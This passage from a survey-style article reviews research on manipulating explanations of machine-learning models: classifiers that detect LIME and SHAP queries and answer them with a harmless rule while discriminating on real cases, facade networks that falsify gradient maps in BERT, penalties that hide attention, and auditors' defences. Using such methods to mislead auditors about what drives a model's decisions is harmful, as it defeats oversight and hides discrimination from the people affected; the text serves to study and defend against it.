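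*GeoEdit* (2026), a method for editing pictures with a diffusion model, may offer a way to estimate the projection with less computation. It slightly changes the model's starting noise in many random directions, generates an image from each version, and takes the main directions in which the images differ as the tangent space. It uses no derivatives of the generator, and its mathematical analysis includes a bound on the estimate's error. The result is the same kind of projector that took Anders and colleagues 48 hours to compute for CIFAR-10.

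The choice of generator would still matter. Bordt and colleagues observed in 2022 that the best generators needed codes almost as long as the images. If the code has nearly $D$ dimensions, its tangent space contains nearly every direction, and the projection removes almost none of what a manipulator has added. If the code is too short, the projection also removes part of what the network uses.

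## Are explainers that only query the model harder to deceive?

LIME and SHAP never use weights or gradients, so a developer can't mislead them by changing only the slopes at the data points. They are vulnerable because they run the model on altered copies of the input. Most of these copies are off-manifold, and correct predictions on real data reveal as little about the model's outputs there as they do about its slopes. Deceiving LIME or SHAP also takes less work than deceiving a gradient method, because the developer doesn't have to train a network toward a false map, only to detect the altered copies and return different outputs for them.

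LIME and SHAP produce unrealistic inputs in different ways. For tables, LIME adds random noise to each column independently, so a defendant may end up with 1.3 prior convictions. SHAP mixes real and reference entries. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where this mixing can combine the marital status "never married" with the family role "husband".

### One rule for people and another for queries

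Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model with two branches. A detector $d$ first decides whether an input is a real case, and the model then answers with

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{biased}}(x) & \text{if } d(x) = 1 \text{ (real case)} \\ f_{\text{harmless}}(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To train the detector, a developer takes real records, alters copies of them the way the explainer would, and fits a classifier to tell the two apart. Slack and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Real people then get the biased decision, while the explainer gets answers that come mostly from the harmless rule. The method doesn't require a neural network, but a company could put such a detector in front of any network if it lets outsiders only submit inputs and read outputs.

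"Fooling LIME and SHAP" tests its attack on three public data sets. One of them, COMPAS, contains records from Florida, including the risk scores that a commercial program gave defendants. For each data set, the biased rule uses only one sensitive column, and the harmless rule uses a decoy.

| Data | Cases | Biased rule | Harmless rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants | high risk of reoffending if African American | high risk if a random column is 1 |
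| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | good customer if male | good customer if the loan rate is an above-average share of income |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | low violent crime if the share of white residents is above average | low violent crime if a random column is 1 |

Another version for COMPAS and Communities and Crime uses two random columns, and its harmless rule depends on whether exactly one of them is 1.

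The table shows how the model handles an invented COMPAS defendant and four altered copies of him, of the kind LIME makes. The defendant is African American and 25 years old, with two prior convictions and a 1 in the decoy column.

| Input | Race | Decoy | Age | Prior convictions | Branch | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | African American | 1 | 25 | 2 | biased | high risk |
| Copy A | other | 1 | 31.4 | −0.7 | harmless | high risk |
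| Copy B | African American | 0 | 19.2 | 3.6 | harmless | low risk |
| Copy C | other | 0 | 27.8 | 1.3 | harmless | low risk |
| Copy D | African American | 1 | 22.3 | 0.4 | harmless | high risk |

The model rates a copy high risk when its decoy is 1 and low risk when its decoy is 0, regardless of race. If high risk counts as 1 and low risk as 0, a linear model fitted to these ratings gives the decoy a weight of 1 and race a weight of 0. These weights describe the copies correctly, but the model rated the defendant himself high risk because of his race, and would have done the same if his decoy had been 0.

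SHAP is harder to deceive because its attributions have to add up to the difference between the model's output for the real person, which comes from the biased branch, and its average output on the reference data. Suppose the detector catches every mixture and every reference input, and the decoy is 1 in half of the reference data. The average reference output is then 0.5. The deception is still complete for the defendant in the table, because the decoy receives the whole difference of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and race receives nothing.

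If his decoy is 0 instead, the model still rates him high risk, but it outputs 0 for every mixture that includes his decoy value. The decoy alone would account for $-0.5$, but the attributions have to add up to $+0.5$. The remaining 1 appears only when all of his entries are in place at once, and the Shapley formula divides such a joint effect equally among the columns. With eight columns, each gets $1/8$, so race receives 0.125, the same as age and the other unused columns, and the decoy receives $-0.375$. An auditor could tell that the decoy does not explain the decision, but not that race does.

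Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, rebuilt the manipulated models with the same data and rules, and counted how often each explainer ranked each column first. An accurate explanation would always rank the sensitive column first, because the real decisions depend only on that column. The table gives percentages of the explained cases, and where there are two decoys it combines their percentages.

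| Data | Decoys | LIME: sensitive first | LIME: decoy first | SHAP: sensitive first | SHAP: decoy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1 | 0.0 | 84.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| COMPAS | 1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.9 | 90.9 |
| COMPAS | 2 | 0.3 | 91.8 | 35.0 | 41.2 |
| Communities and Crime | 1 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 4.0 | 87.0 |
| Communities and Crime | 2 | 0.0 | 89.0 | 1.0 | 99.0 |

LIME almost never ranked the sensitive feature first. SHAP ranked it first for about a third of defendants in one version of the COMPAS test, and in at most 4% of cases elsewhere.

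A developer who wants to deceive SHAP also has to discriminate less consistently than one who wants to deceive LIME. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, found that the detectors separated real cases from queries correctly about 99% of the time for LIME, but only 71% to 85% of the time for SHAP, whose queries are partly made of the person's own entries. When a detector mistakes a real person for a query, that person is sent to the harmless rule. In the German Credit model built to deceive SHAP, 17% of real applicants got a different decision from the one the biased rule would have given. In the models built to deceive LIME, the figure was never above 1%.

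### Checking the answers against real cases

Carmichael and Scheirer also looked for a way to expose the second branch from its answers. The auditor collects real cases, runs the model on them and stores the decisions. For each query that the explainer makes, the auditor finds the 15 most similar stored cases and checks whether their decisions agree with the answer to the query. The score is

$$s = \frac{D_{\text{other}}}{D_{\text{other}} + D_{\text{same}}},$$

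where $D_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to the farthest of these neighbours with the same answer and $D_{\text{other}}$ the distance to the farthest with a different one. If the distances are 1 and 3, the score is 0.75. If no neighbour has the same answer, $D_{\text{same}}$ counts as infinite and the score is 0. Copy B in the table would probably score low, because the model rates it low risk while it rates the African American defendants around it high risk.

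To find out whether a model has a second branch, Carmichael and Scheirer compared the scores of the queries with the scores of held-out real cases. The gap, roughly the difference between the two averages, should be large when the model answers queries by another rule. For SHAP, it was between −0.05 and 0.00 for honest models and between 0.12 and 0.25 for manipulated ones, so a threshold is easy to set. For LIME, it was between 0.07 and 0.11 for honest models and between 0.12 and 0.30 for manipulated ones, so only a threshold between 0.11 and 0.12 separates the two groups. That window is no wider than the variation between repeated runs, which was 0.01 to 0.02, so an auditor who had to fix the threshold in advance could easily get it wrong. Honest models have a larger gap with LIME because its queries lie so far from real cases that the models' answers often disagree with their decisions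 on the nearest real cases.

An auditor can use the same score to repair an explanation by throwing out every query that scores below a threshold, generating new ones until there are enough, and running LIME or SHAP on the remaining queries. This returned race to the top of the ranking for COMPAS and gender to the top for German Credit. Carmichael and Scheirer also measured how well each ranking matched the columns that the model used. For LIME on COMPAS with two decoys, the manipulation lowered this measure from 0.31 to 0.10, and the filter raised it back to 0.31.

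Filtering did not fully work for LIME on Communities and Crime with one decoy, where the sensitive column ranked second more often, but not first. The table of copies shows a likely reason. A perfect filter would discard copies A and B, whose answers contradict the biased rule, and keep C and D, whose answers happen to agree with it. But in C and D the decoy is 1 exactly when the person is African American, so a linear model can't tell which of the two columns matters. Two decoys avoid this problem because neither random column predicts the answer by itself. Similarly, on COMPAS the filtered LIME explanations differed slightly from the honest ones with one decoy (0.05 on the paper's measure of disagreement) and not at all with two.

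The method requires real records that the auditor has collected independently, although a tenth of the COMPAS data worked nearly as well as the whole. It also requires many queries, which may cost money and make the company suspicious. A model could recognise an explainer by a run of similar queries, and Carmichael and Scheirer suggest mixing the queries for different people to prevent this. They did not test a model that uses its harmless rule only occasionally, or one with milder bias. Milder bias might be harder to find, because few of the answers would look odd if the two rules agreed about most people.

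### Making the queries look like real cases

Another remedy is to make the explainer's queries resemble real data, so that the detector cannot tell them apart. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) propose this in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, which compares the two-branch model to the diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during it.

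A table of houses with two columns, size and price, illustrates the problem. To hide the price of a large house, SHAP fills in prices from the reference data, including those of small houses. The resulting combinations of large size and low price are unrealistic, which lets a model detect the explainer. A generator that has learned how size and price are related would fill in mostly high prices. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried three generators, based on a forest of decision trees, a network that models the data as a set of bell-shaped clusters, and an autoencoder. They tested the two-branch models against explainers that used these generators. To make the test fair, they also trained detectors on the generators' output, as a well-informed developer would.

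The tree and cluster generators made LIME considerably harder to deceive on COMPAS and German Credit but did not help on Communities and Crime. Many of that dataset's 100 columns are shares of a population that must add up to 1, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the generators miss such strict relations while the detector picks them up. The autoencoder made LIME easier to deceive, probably because its settings were poor. SHAP benefited most from the tree generator but remained less robust than the improved LIME, perhaps because it still combines generated entries with the person's own.

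IME, an older method, was already the most robust of the three with its ordinary sampling. It also estimates Shapley values, but instead of fitting a linear model, it swaps in entries from existing records and averages the changes in the model's output.

Better sampling can also change the explanations of models that were not designed to deceive. The differences were negligible for SHAP and IME but large for LIME, so an auditor who adopts the new version of LIME can't compare its results with old ones. The auditor also needs data to train the generator, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to guarantee access to the training data of sensitive models. They add that better sampling doesn't have to work every time, because a few explanations that identify the sensitive column are enough to alert the auditor.

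Saito, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, also generate more realistic samples for LIME. Carmichael and Scheirer mention a version of SHAP that takes its reference data from the neighbourhood of the case, and a version of LIME in which every query must obey rules written by experts. Both of these reduced the effect of the manipulation, but the second works only on discrete data and depends on having such experts.

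### Shapley values that stay on the data manifold

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, changed the way SHAP computes $v(S)$, the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. Standard SHAP draws the unknown features $x'_{\bar S}$ from the data without regard to the known ones $x_S$. Frye and colleagues draw only from cases that are compatible with what is known:

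$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x')}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x' \mid x_S)}\big[f(x')\big].$$

For somebody who has never married, the second version leaves out husbands. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

The on-manifold version never runs the model on an impossible input, so two models that agree on all real cases get the same attributions. The loan model of Anders and colleagues, in which the bank used a redundant tax column to hide the weight of gender, shows the effect. Suppose that half of the applicants are women, that the average income is 0.3, and that income does not depend on gender. For the woman with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2, the Shapley values of the score are:

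| Shapley values | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original model | −0.9 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Standard, manipulated model | −0.9 | 80.02 | −80 |
| On-manifold, either model | −0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Frye and colleagues found something similar in a trained network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people, but the standard Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The on-manifold Shapley values were similar for both networks.

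Standard Shapley values can also be wrong when nobody has manipulated anything. In one experiment, each row of data held 20 noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In one row out of a hundred, the first five readings took the opposite value, and a model learned to find these outliers without error. A correct explanation of an outlier would rank the first five columns highest. Standard Shapley values failed to do so in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two thirds when there was more. On-manifold Shapley values failed much less often. The standard method mixes columns from different rows, which turns ordinary rows into outliers.

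The drawback appears in the last row of the loan table, where taxes get credit, as with the projected gradients, although the original model ignores them. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, regard this as a mistake about cause and effect. They argue that an explanation should show what happens to the output when somebody sets a feature to a given value, and changing only the taxes column does not change the original model's score. They approve of the SHAP software drawing the unknown features independently, and call attempts to improve on this conceptually flawed. *Null importance* (2026) explains more generally that a feature that adds nothing to the full set can still contribute to smaller sets, so its Shapley value need not be zero.

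Others see the same property as an advantage. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call this disagreement the indirect influence debate. Suppose a bank deletes the gender column and reconstructs gender exactly from the remaining columns. Its decisions stay the same, but the standard Shapley value for gender is now zero, while the on-manifold value is unchanged. Someone looking for discrimination wants the on-manifold answer, while someone who wants to know which columns the program reads wants the standard one. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) likewise argues that each version is meaningful in its proper context. The disagreement is mostly about what an auditor wants to know, but an on-manifold value for race can't prove that the model uses the race column.

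*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise. It sets features independently, as Janzing and colleagues demand, but counts only the resulting inputs that fall in a region where real data are common. An auditor finds this region by training a classifier to recognise realistic inputs, much like the developer's detector. This protects against a developer who has changed the model's answers outside the region. But when two columns determine each other, hardly any independent mixtures fall in the region. With the woman's income set to 0.5, the only realistic mixtures have taxes of 0.2, so taxes again get an attribution of 0.01.

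All these methods also depend on how well the auditor can model the data. Real data rarely contain enough people who share a given combination of entries, so Frye and colleagues train either a generative model or a second network that estimates $v_{\text{on}}$ directly. Errors in either model lead to errors in the attributions.

### Using only decisions that the model has already made

The method that Rawal and colleagues tested against LIME and SHAP makes no new queries. Rule of Thumb takes a set of real cases and the decisions that the model $C$ made on them, and looks for one function per feature such that, for every set $J$ of known features,

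$$C(x) \approx F\Big(\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Big).$$

$G$ is the best guess when nothing is known, and $F$ turns the sum into a probability. Rawal and colleagues fit the functions to the decisions while randomly hiding features, so that the sum must be a reasonable guess whichever features are known. The attribution of feature $j$ is $f_j(x_j)$, the amount by which to revise the guess on learning that feature's value. Explaining 100 German Credit decisions this way took less than half a second, compared with 32 seconds for SHAP.

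Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive column first far more often than LIME or SHAP did on the ten manipulated models behind the earlier table, five built to deceive LIME and five to deceive SHAP. It did so for every person in the six models for COMPAS and German Credit, and for 89.5% to 91.0% of cases in the four models for Communities and Crime. In the remaining cases, the column ranked first was neither the sensitive one nor a decoy. Several columns in that dataset probably predict the decision almost as well as the share of white residents does.

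Rule of Thumb succeeds because real cases almost never reach the harmless branch. In the recorded decisions, race predicts nearly everything and the random decoy predicts nothing. An auditor could see this without an explainer by comparing the decisions for each group. The test shows that Rule of Thumb withstands a manipulation aimed at altered inputs, which it does not use, but a developer who knew about Rule of Thumb might still be able to deceive it.

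Rule of Thumb ranks features by how well they predict the decisions, so, like the on-manifold values, it can credit a feature that the model ignores. It also adds up one function per feature, so it can miss a rule that depends on a combination of features. Suppose a model refuses black women and white men and accepts everyone else, and the four groups are equally large. The chance of refusal is then one half for each race and each gender, so Rule of Thumb would give both features an attribution of zero. SHAP, run on a version of this model that was not built to deceive it, would give each feature half the credit.

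## Can the explanations of text models be manipulated in the same way?

Researchers have done this with text classifiers. A text network first turns each word into a vector of several hundred numbers, and gradient methods compute the slope of the output with respect to every one of them. Since a reader wants one score per word, the software has to combine the slopes. Wang and colleagues use gradient times input, add up the products within each word, and divide by the total for the sentence:

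$$a_i = \frac{\left|\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal{L}\cdot x_i\right|}{\sum_j \left|\nabla_{x_j}\mathcal{L}\cdot x_j\right|},$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of word $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for the class that the network predicts. Take the phrase "brilliant film" with the vectors $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, and suppose the slopes are $(-0.4, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, -0.05)$. The products add up to $-0.7$ for "brilliant" and $-0.05$ for "film", so "brilliant" gets 93% of the attribution.

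Text gives a manipulator more freedom than images do. A photograph can change slightly and stay realistic, but real sentences are isolated points in the space of word vectors, with no word halfway between "film" and "movie". In the theorem of Anders and colleagues, this corresponds to a data manifold of dimension zero, so correct predictions do not constrain the model's gradient in any direction. Their remedy keeps only the part of a saliency map that runs along the data, so here it would remove the whole map.

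### A second network that supplies the gradients

Wang and colleagues left the classifier alone and trained a small second network, which they call a facade, to supply false gradients. Its training objective is

$$-\lambda_g \sum_{j \in A} a_j - H\big(g(y \mid x)\big), \qquad \lambda_g = 1000 .$$

$A$ contains the words that should look important, and the first term rewards high attribution to them. $H$ is the entropy of the facade's predictions, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, so the second term keeps the facade from favouring any class. The manipulator then adds the facade's outputs to those of the original classifier.

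The facade's logits must differ slightly from one another, and these differences must change steeply with the vectors of the chosen words. The attribution is based on the loss, where anything common to all the logits cancels, so a facade with exactly equal logits for every sentence and every nearby vector would not change the attribution.

The main classifiers were versions of BERT, which reads a whole text at once and is a transformer, the architecture of today's language models. They had to judge the sentiment of film reviews, decide whether one sentence follows from another, answer questions about a passage, and tell from a biography whether somebody is a surgeon or another kind of physician. One facade highlighted the first word of the text, and another highlighted stop words such as "the" and "of". The table gives the results for the first word, in percent, before and after the merger.

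| Task | Accuracy | Gradient ranks first word highest | Gradient attribution of first word | Integrated gradients rank first word highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.7 → 92.8 | 8.3 → 99.5 | 6.2 → 67.8 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Inference | 90.7 → 90.5 | 0.6 → 98.3 | 2.3 → 75.0 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Question answering | 77.0 → 77.0 | 0.5 → 49.0 | 1.0 → 11.4 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Biographies | 95.9 → 95.5 | 5.8 → 97.4 | 2.7 → 56.7 | 1.0 → 2.9 |

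The drop in accuracy on the biographies amounts to one additional error among 313 validation texts. Making the gradient highlight stop words worked somewhat less well. The gradient ranked a stop word highest in 41% to 97% of cases, and in question answering the share of exactly correct answers fell from 77.0% to 73.4%. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads word by word, was also easy to manipulate. Its gradient ranked the first word highest in 81% of reviews, up from 2%.

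SmoothGrad maps changed almost as much as gradient maps, while integrated gradients barely changed. Wang and colleagues explain this by implementation invariance, which means that integrated gradients give the same attributions for networks with equal outputs. The plain gradient also has this property, so it can't be the whole reason. Completeness probably matters more. It requires the facade's attributions to add up to the change in its output between the baseline and the sentence, which is small if the facade is nearly neutral at both. If almost all of the facade's attribution falls on one word, that word's attribution must be small too. Anders and colleagues produced a picture of the number 42 under integrated gradients, but it covered many pixels, whose attributions could be large and still cancel out. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they also trained against integrated gradients directly.

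The resistance weakened when the manipulator first fine-tuned the original classifier to have small gradients. Integrated gradients then ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of film reviews, but still in only 5.6% of inference cases.

Two other tools that rely on gradients also gave misleading results. Input reduction repeatedly deletes the word with the lowest attribution until the prediction changes, then presents the words left just before the change as the important part. For film reviews, the share of stop words in these remainders rose from 22% to 62%. HotFlip replaces the words with the steepest gradients until the classifier makes a mistake. With the original network, one replacement was enough for 31.7% of the reviews. With the merged network that pointed to the first word, a similar share needed two, because HotFlip typically replaced that word first.

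### Why merge two networks instead of fine-tuning one?

Fine-tuning a model to produce a false saliency map, as Heo and colleagues did with images, changes the weights that produce its predictions. Wang and colleagues tried this with text in preliminary experiments, and accuracy fell noticeably. Merging networks instead leaves the original weights unchanged, and the merged network made the same prediction as the original for 99% of the film reviews and 98% of the inference cases.

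The new map is also more clearly false. After the fine-tuning by Dimanov and colleagues, nobody could say how much of the change in the explanation was concealment and how much came from a real change in what the network used. A merged model still contains the whole original classifier. The facade alone scores 48.5% on film reviews (two classes) and 32.9% on inference (three classes), about the same as guessing, so it can't be responsible for the correct answers.

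A facade can also be reused. Wang and colleagues removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data for their biography classifier so that it would learn to use gender. To hide this bias, they merged the classifier with the stop-word facade they had trained on film reviews. Pronouns such as "he" and "her" received 15% more gradient attribution than the average word before the merger and 56% less afterwards. Under integrated gradients, the pronouns' attribution stayed well above average.

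The two networks need not stay visibly separate. Their vectors can sit side by side, and each pair of weight matrices becomes one larger matrix with zeros where the networks would otherwise interact:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0\\ 3 & 4 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 9\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 9 & 0\\ 3 & 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

On the left, the first two units belong to the classifier and the third to the facade. On the right, the second and third units are swapped, which doesn't change the output if the neighbouring layers follow the same order. Adding a little noise to the zeros hides the pattern further. The smaller version of BERT uses vectors of 768 numbers and the facade uses vectors of 256. Together they make 1,024, the size used by the larger version of BERT, so standard code for that version can run the merged network.

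Wang and colleagues think an auditor would have difficulty detecting this from the weights, but they did not study how well the concealment works. In a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, the two empty blocks make up three eighths of the entries. Even with noise and a new order, an unusually large share of tiny weights might reveal the merger.

They suggest that an auditor could try to remove the false gradients by fine-tuning the network or training a new one to imitate it. But if the map then changed, the auditor could not tell whether the procedure had exposed a manipulation or merely altered an unmanipulated network.

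They also argue that LIME and SHAP would be unaffected, since neither uses gradients, and advise auditors to use methods as varied as possible. They did not test this, and they left open whether one network could mislead every kind of explainer. *Tamp-X* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2022) partly addressed this question by tampering with the activations inside text classifiers. The classifiers' decisions almost always stayed the same, but explanations from both gradient-based and query-based methods differed significantly from those for the untampered classifiers. The tampered classifiers were also harder to attack with altered inputs, so a developer could present the change as a security improvement.

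### Attention weights

Many text networks contain something that looks like an explanation already. Before it classifies a text, such a network gives each word a weight and forms a weighted sum of the word vectors $h_i$:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}}, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i .$$

The vector $q$ is learned, the attention weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and the rest of the network uses $c$. People often draw the weights as a heatmap over the text. The weights look more trustworthy than a post-hoc explanation because the network computes with them.

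Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to put almost no weight on a chosen set of words while still using them. They added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} - \lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \alpha_i\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of words to hide. If these words hold half of the attention, the penalty is $0.69\lambda$; if they hold 1%, it is $0.01\lambda$.

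The classification tasks were chosen or built so that the hidden words matter. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians, again with very few female surgeons and male physicians, and the hidden words were those that reveal gender. Another was to identify a person's gender in a text whose label depended only on the pronouns. In a sentiment task, each input was a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the whole review had to be hidden. In letters of recommendation, the hidden words were the student's rank and percentile. The table gives percentages for a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, and for BERT, with the attention averaged over its heads (parallel attention units). "Without the words" refers to a network that never saw the hidden words.

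| Network and task | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy before → after | Attention on the words before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, surgeon or physician | 93.3 | 96.4 → 96.7 | 50.3 → under 0.01 |
| BiLSTM, gender | 63.3 | 100 → 100 | 96.8 → under 0.000001 |
| BiLSTM, film review | 49.1 | 76.9 → 61.0 | 77.7 → 0.07 |
| BiLSTM, letters | 74.7 | 77.5 → 74.2 | 4.9 → under 0.01 |
| BERT, surgeon or physician | 95.0 | 97.2 → 97.2 | 13.9 → under 0.001 |
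| BERT, gender | 72.8 | 100 → 99.9 | 80.8 → under 0.001 |
| BERT, film review | 50.4 | 90.8 → 90.6 | 59.0 → under 0.001 |
| BERT, letters | 68.2 | 74.7 → 75.2 | 2.6 → under 0.01 |

In most rows, accuracy hardly changes and stays above what a network can reach without the words, which is evidence that the manipulated network still uses them. The evidence is very strong for gender, where the pronouns determine the label, and much weaker for the surgeons. The manipulated BiLSTM for letters does no better than one that never saw the rank, so it may have stopped using the rank. On film reviews the BiLSTM lost 16 points, and Pruthi and colleagues suspect that it was too small to do both things at once.

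The penalty can also be adapted to fool an auditor who looks at BERT's heads one at a time instead of averaging them. The adapted version targets whichever head gives the hidden words the most weight. For the surgeons, it reduced the highest weight any head gave those words from 99.7% to under 0.001%, with no loss of accuracy.

The clearest evidence comes from artificial tasks in which exactly one input word determines each output word. In one, the network had to repeat a sequence in reverse order. Attention on the correct word fell from 94.1% to 0.01%, but accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.8%, whereas a network without attention reached only 84.1%. Hiding the attention reduced performance more in real translation from English to German. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 24.4 to 23.7 when attention on the matching words fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, and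 to 20.6 when that attention fell to 1.1%.

A network can use a word that has almost no attention weight in at least two ways. In a BiLSTM, each word's vector contains information about its neighbours, so a pronoun can influence the result through the words around it. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to zero after training, the network still identified the gender correctly in over 99% of texts. In the same test, a simpler network, in which words cannot exchange information before the weighted sum, fell to about 50%. It had instead lengthened the pronouns' vectors, because a weight of 0.01 times a value of 100 contributes as much to the sum as a weight of 0.5 times a value of 2. A long vector need not attract attention, since the weight depends only on $q \cdot h_i$ and the vector can be long in a direction perpendicular to $q$.

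To test whether people would notice the manipulation, Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students 50 biographies with highlighted words from each of three BiLSTMs, all about 96% accurate. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original attention, and none when they saw the manipulated attention. They rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions at 3.00 out of 4 for the original network and 2.67 for the manipulated one, which still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine". The third network had learned attention as different as possible from the original. Its highlights also hid gender completely but scored only 1.00, because they mostly fell on a single uninformative word. The study had only three participants, though they agreed almost perfectly with one another.

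### Does attention explain anything in the first place?

When this experiment appeared, researchers were already arguing about whether ordinary attention weights explain predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) had required that attention agree with other measures of importance and that different attention weights lead to different predictions. Neither requirement was met consistently in BiLSTMs. The rank correlation between attention and gradients, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, was about 0.4 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts, compared with around 0.65 for both in networks that do not mix neighbouring words. Jain and Wallace could also replace the weights for a text with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction.

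Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the replaced weights, because no network had produced them and the search could choose new ones for every text. They also argued that a prediction may have more than one explanation. They therefore trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This worked for all four of the data sets they kept, but the weights could not be changed as much as when they were chosen separately for each text. They then used the weights in a simple classifier that looks at words one at a time. On a large set of film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitating networks' weights, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary attention evidently does contain information about which words matter.

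The objection about invented weights does not apply to Pruthi and colleagues, because their networks use the misleading weights. They prove that a network can use a word even when it gives that word a low attention weight. They do not prove that attention is uninformative in a network that was not trained to mislead, and the students who saw the original weights drew the right conclusion from them.

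*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the debate and finds that whether attention explains a model's behavior depends on the task. Attention in transformers follows grammatical relations fairly well, but when a model classifies single texts, attention reveals little about the reasons for its decision. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) still describes the matter as a debate and discusses combining attention with gradients and other established methods.

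Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the text-generating models GPT-2, OPT and two LLaMA models so that articles, prepositions and punctuation received 16% to 24% more attention. Performance did not change in GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA. The larger LLaMA showed preliminary signs of worse performance, and in OPT gains and losses roughly cancelled. They conclude that attention mostly describes the computation without controlling it. But the attention per word rose only from about 1.1% to at most 1.4%, so a small effect on behaviour is hardly surprising.

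### Large language models and vision-language models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in training a large generative model, or a vision-language model such as CLIP, to give false attribution maps while preserving its outputs. The evidence for text comes from BERT-sized or smaller classifiers and small translation networks.

Most related work manipulates explanations by changing the input. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) altered texts imperceptibly. *eXIAA* (2025) altered images and had more success with a vision transformer than with a ResNet. Babadi and Karimipour, whose attack on CLIP also changes the input, describe the robustness of explanations in vision-language models as largely unexplored.

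Two recent studies change a language model, but not to manipulate its explanations. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines text transformers trained to misbehave when a trigger word appears. In a review containing the trigger "entirely", the attribution moved to that word from "brilliant", previously the most important word. The map correctly shows the effect of the trigger, which the attacker had not tried to hide from the explanation. Changing a model therefore does not by itself falsify its maps. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) scrambles the internals of a small GPT-2 with permutations and linear transformations, a method meant to protect users' text on rented servers. The paper tests how well several tools for analysing those internals still work, including one that attributes the next word to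 individual layers. This scrambling may make an analysis fail, but it is not designed to make the analysis show a chosen result.

The gap matters because developers already rely on such maps. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports that masking about two of the highest-ranked input words was enough, on average, to turn a language model away from a wrong output. It recommends attribution for debugging prompts and monitoring training.

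Large language models are mathematically open to the same manipulation. They also apply softmax to their logits, one for each word in the vocabulary, so adding the same function to every logit would work as it does for image classes. Explaining the difference between two words' logits would again cancel the added function, but not necessarily a facade. A facade would take little compute to train, because the large model's weights could stay fixed. But it would have to remain nearly neutral over the whole vocabulary at every step, since a single changed word can alter everything that follows in a long text.

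## How do we know that the manipulated map is the wrong one?

Changing a network's weights to manipulate its map may also change the reasons for its decisions, and the new map may describe those new reasons correctly. Heo and colleagues raise this objection against their own experiments. Its strength depends on what the manipulation changed. Some manipulations change nothing that the network computes, some change its outputs only for inputs that never occur, and some also change its predictions on real data.

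### Networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for every input, however differently the networks are built. They require an attribution method to give such networks identical attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. They argue that attribution divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input, and that this definition does not involve the network's wiring. A network also often has more weights than it needs to represent a function, so training can end at different weights for the same function, depending on the random values it started from. They argue that this difference should not change the explanation.

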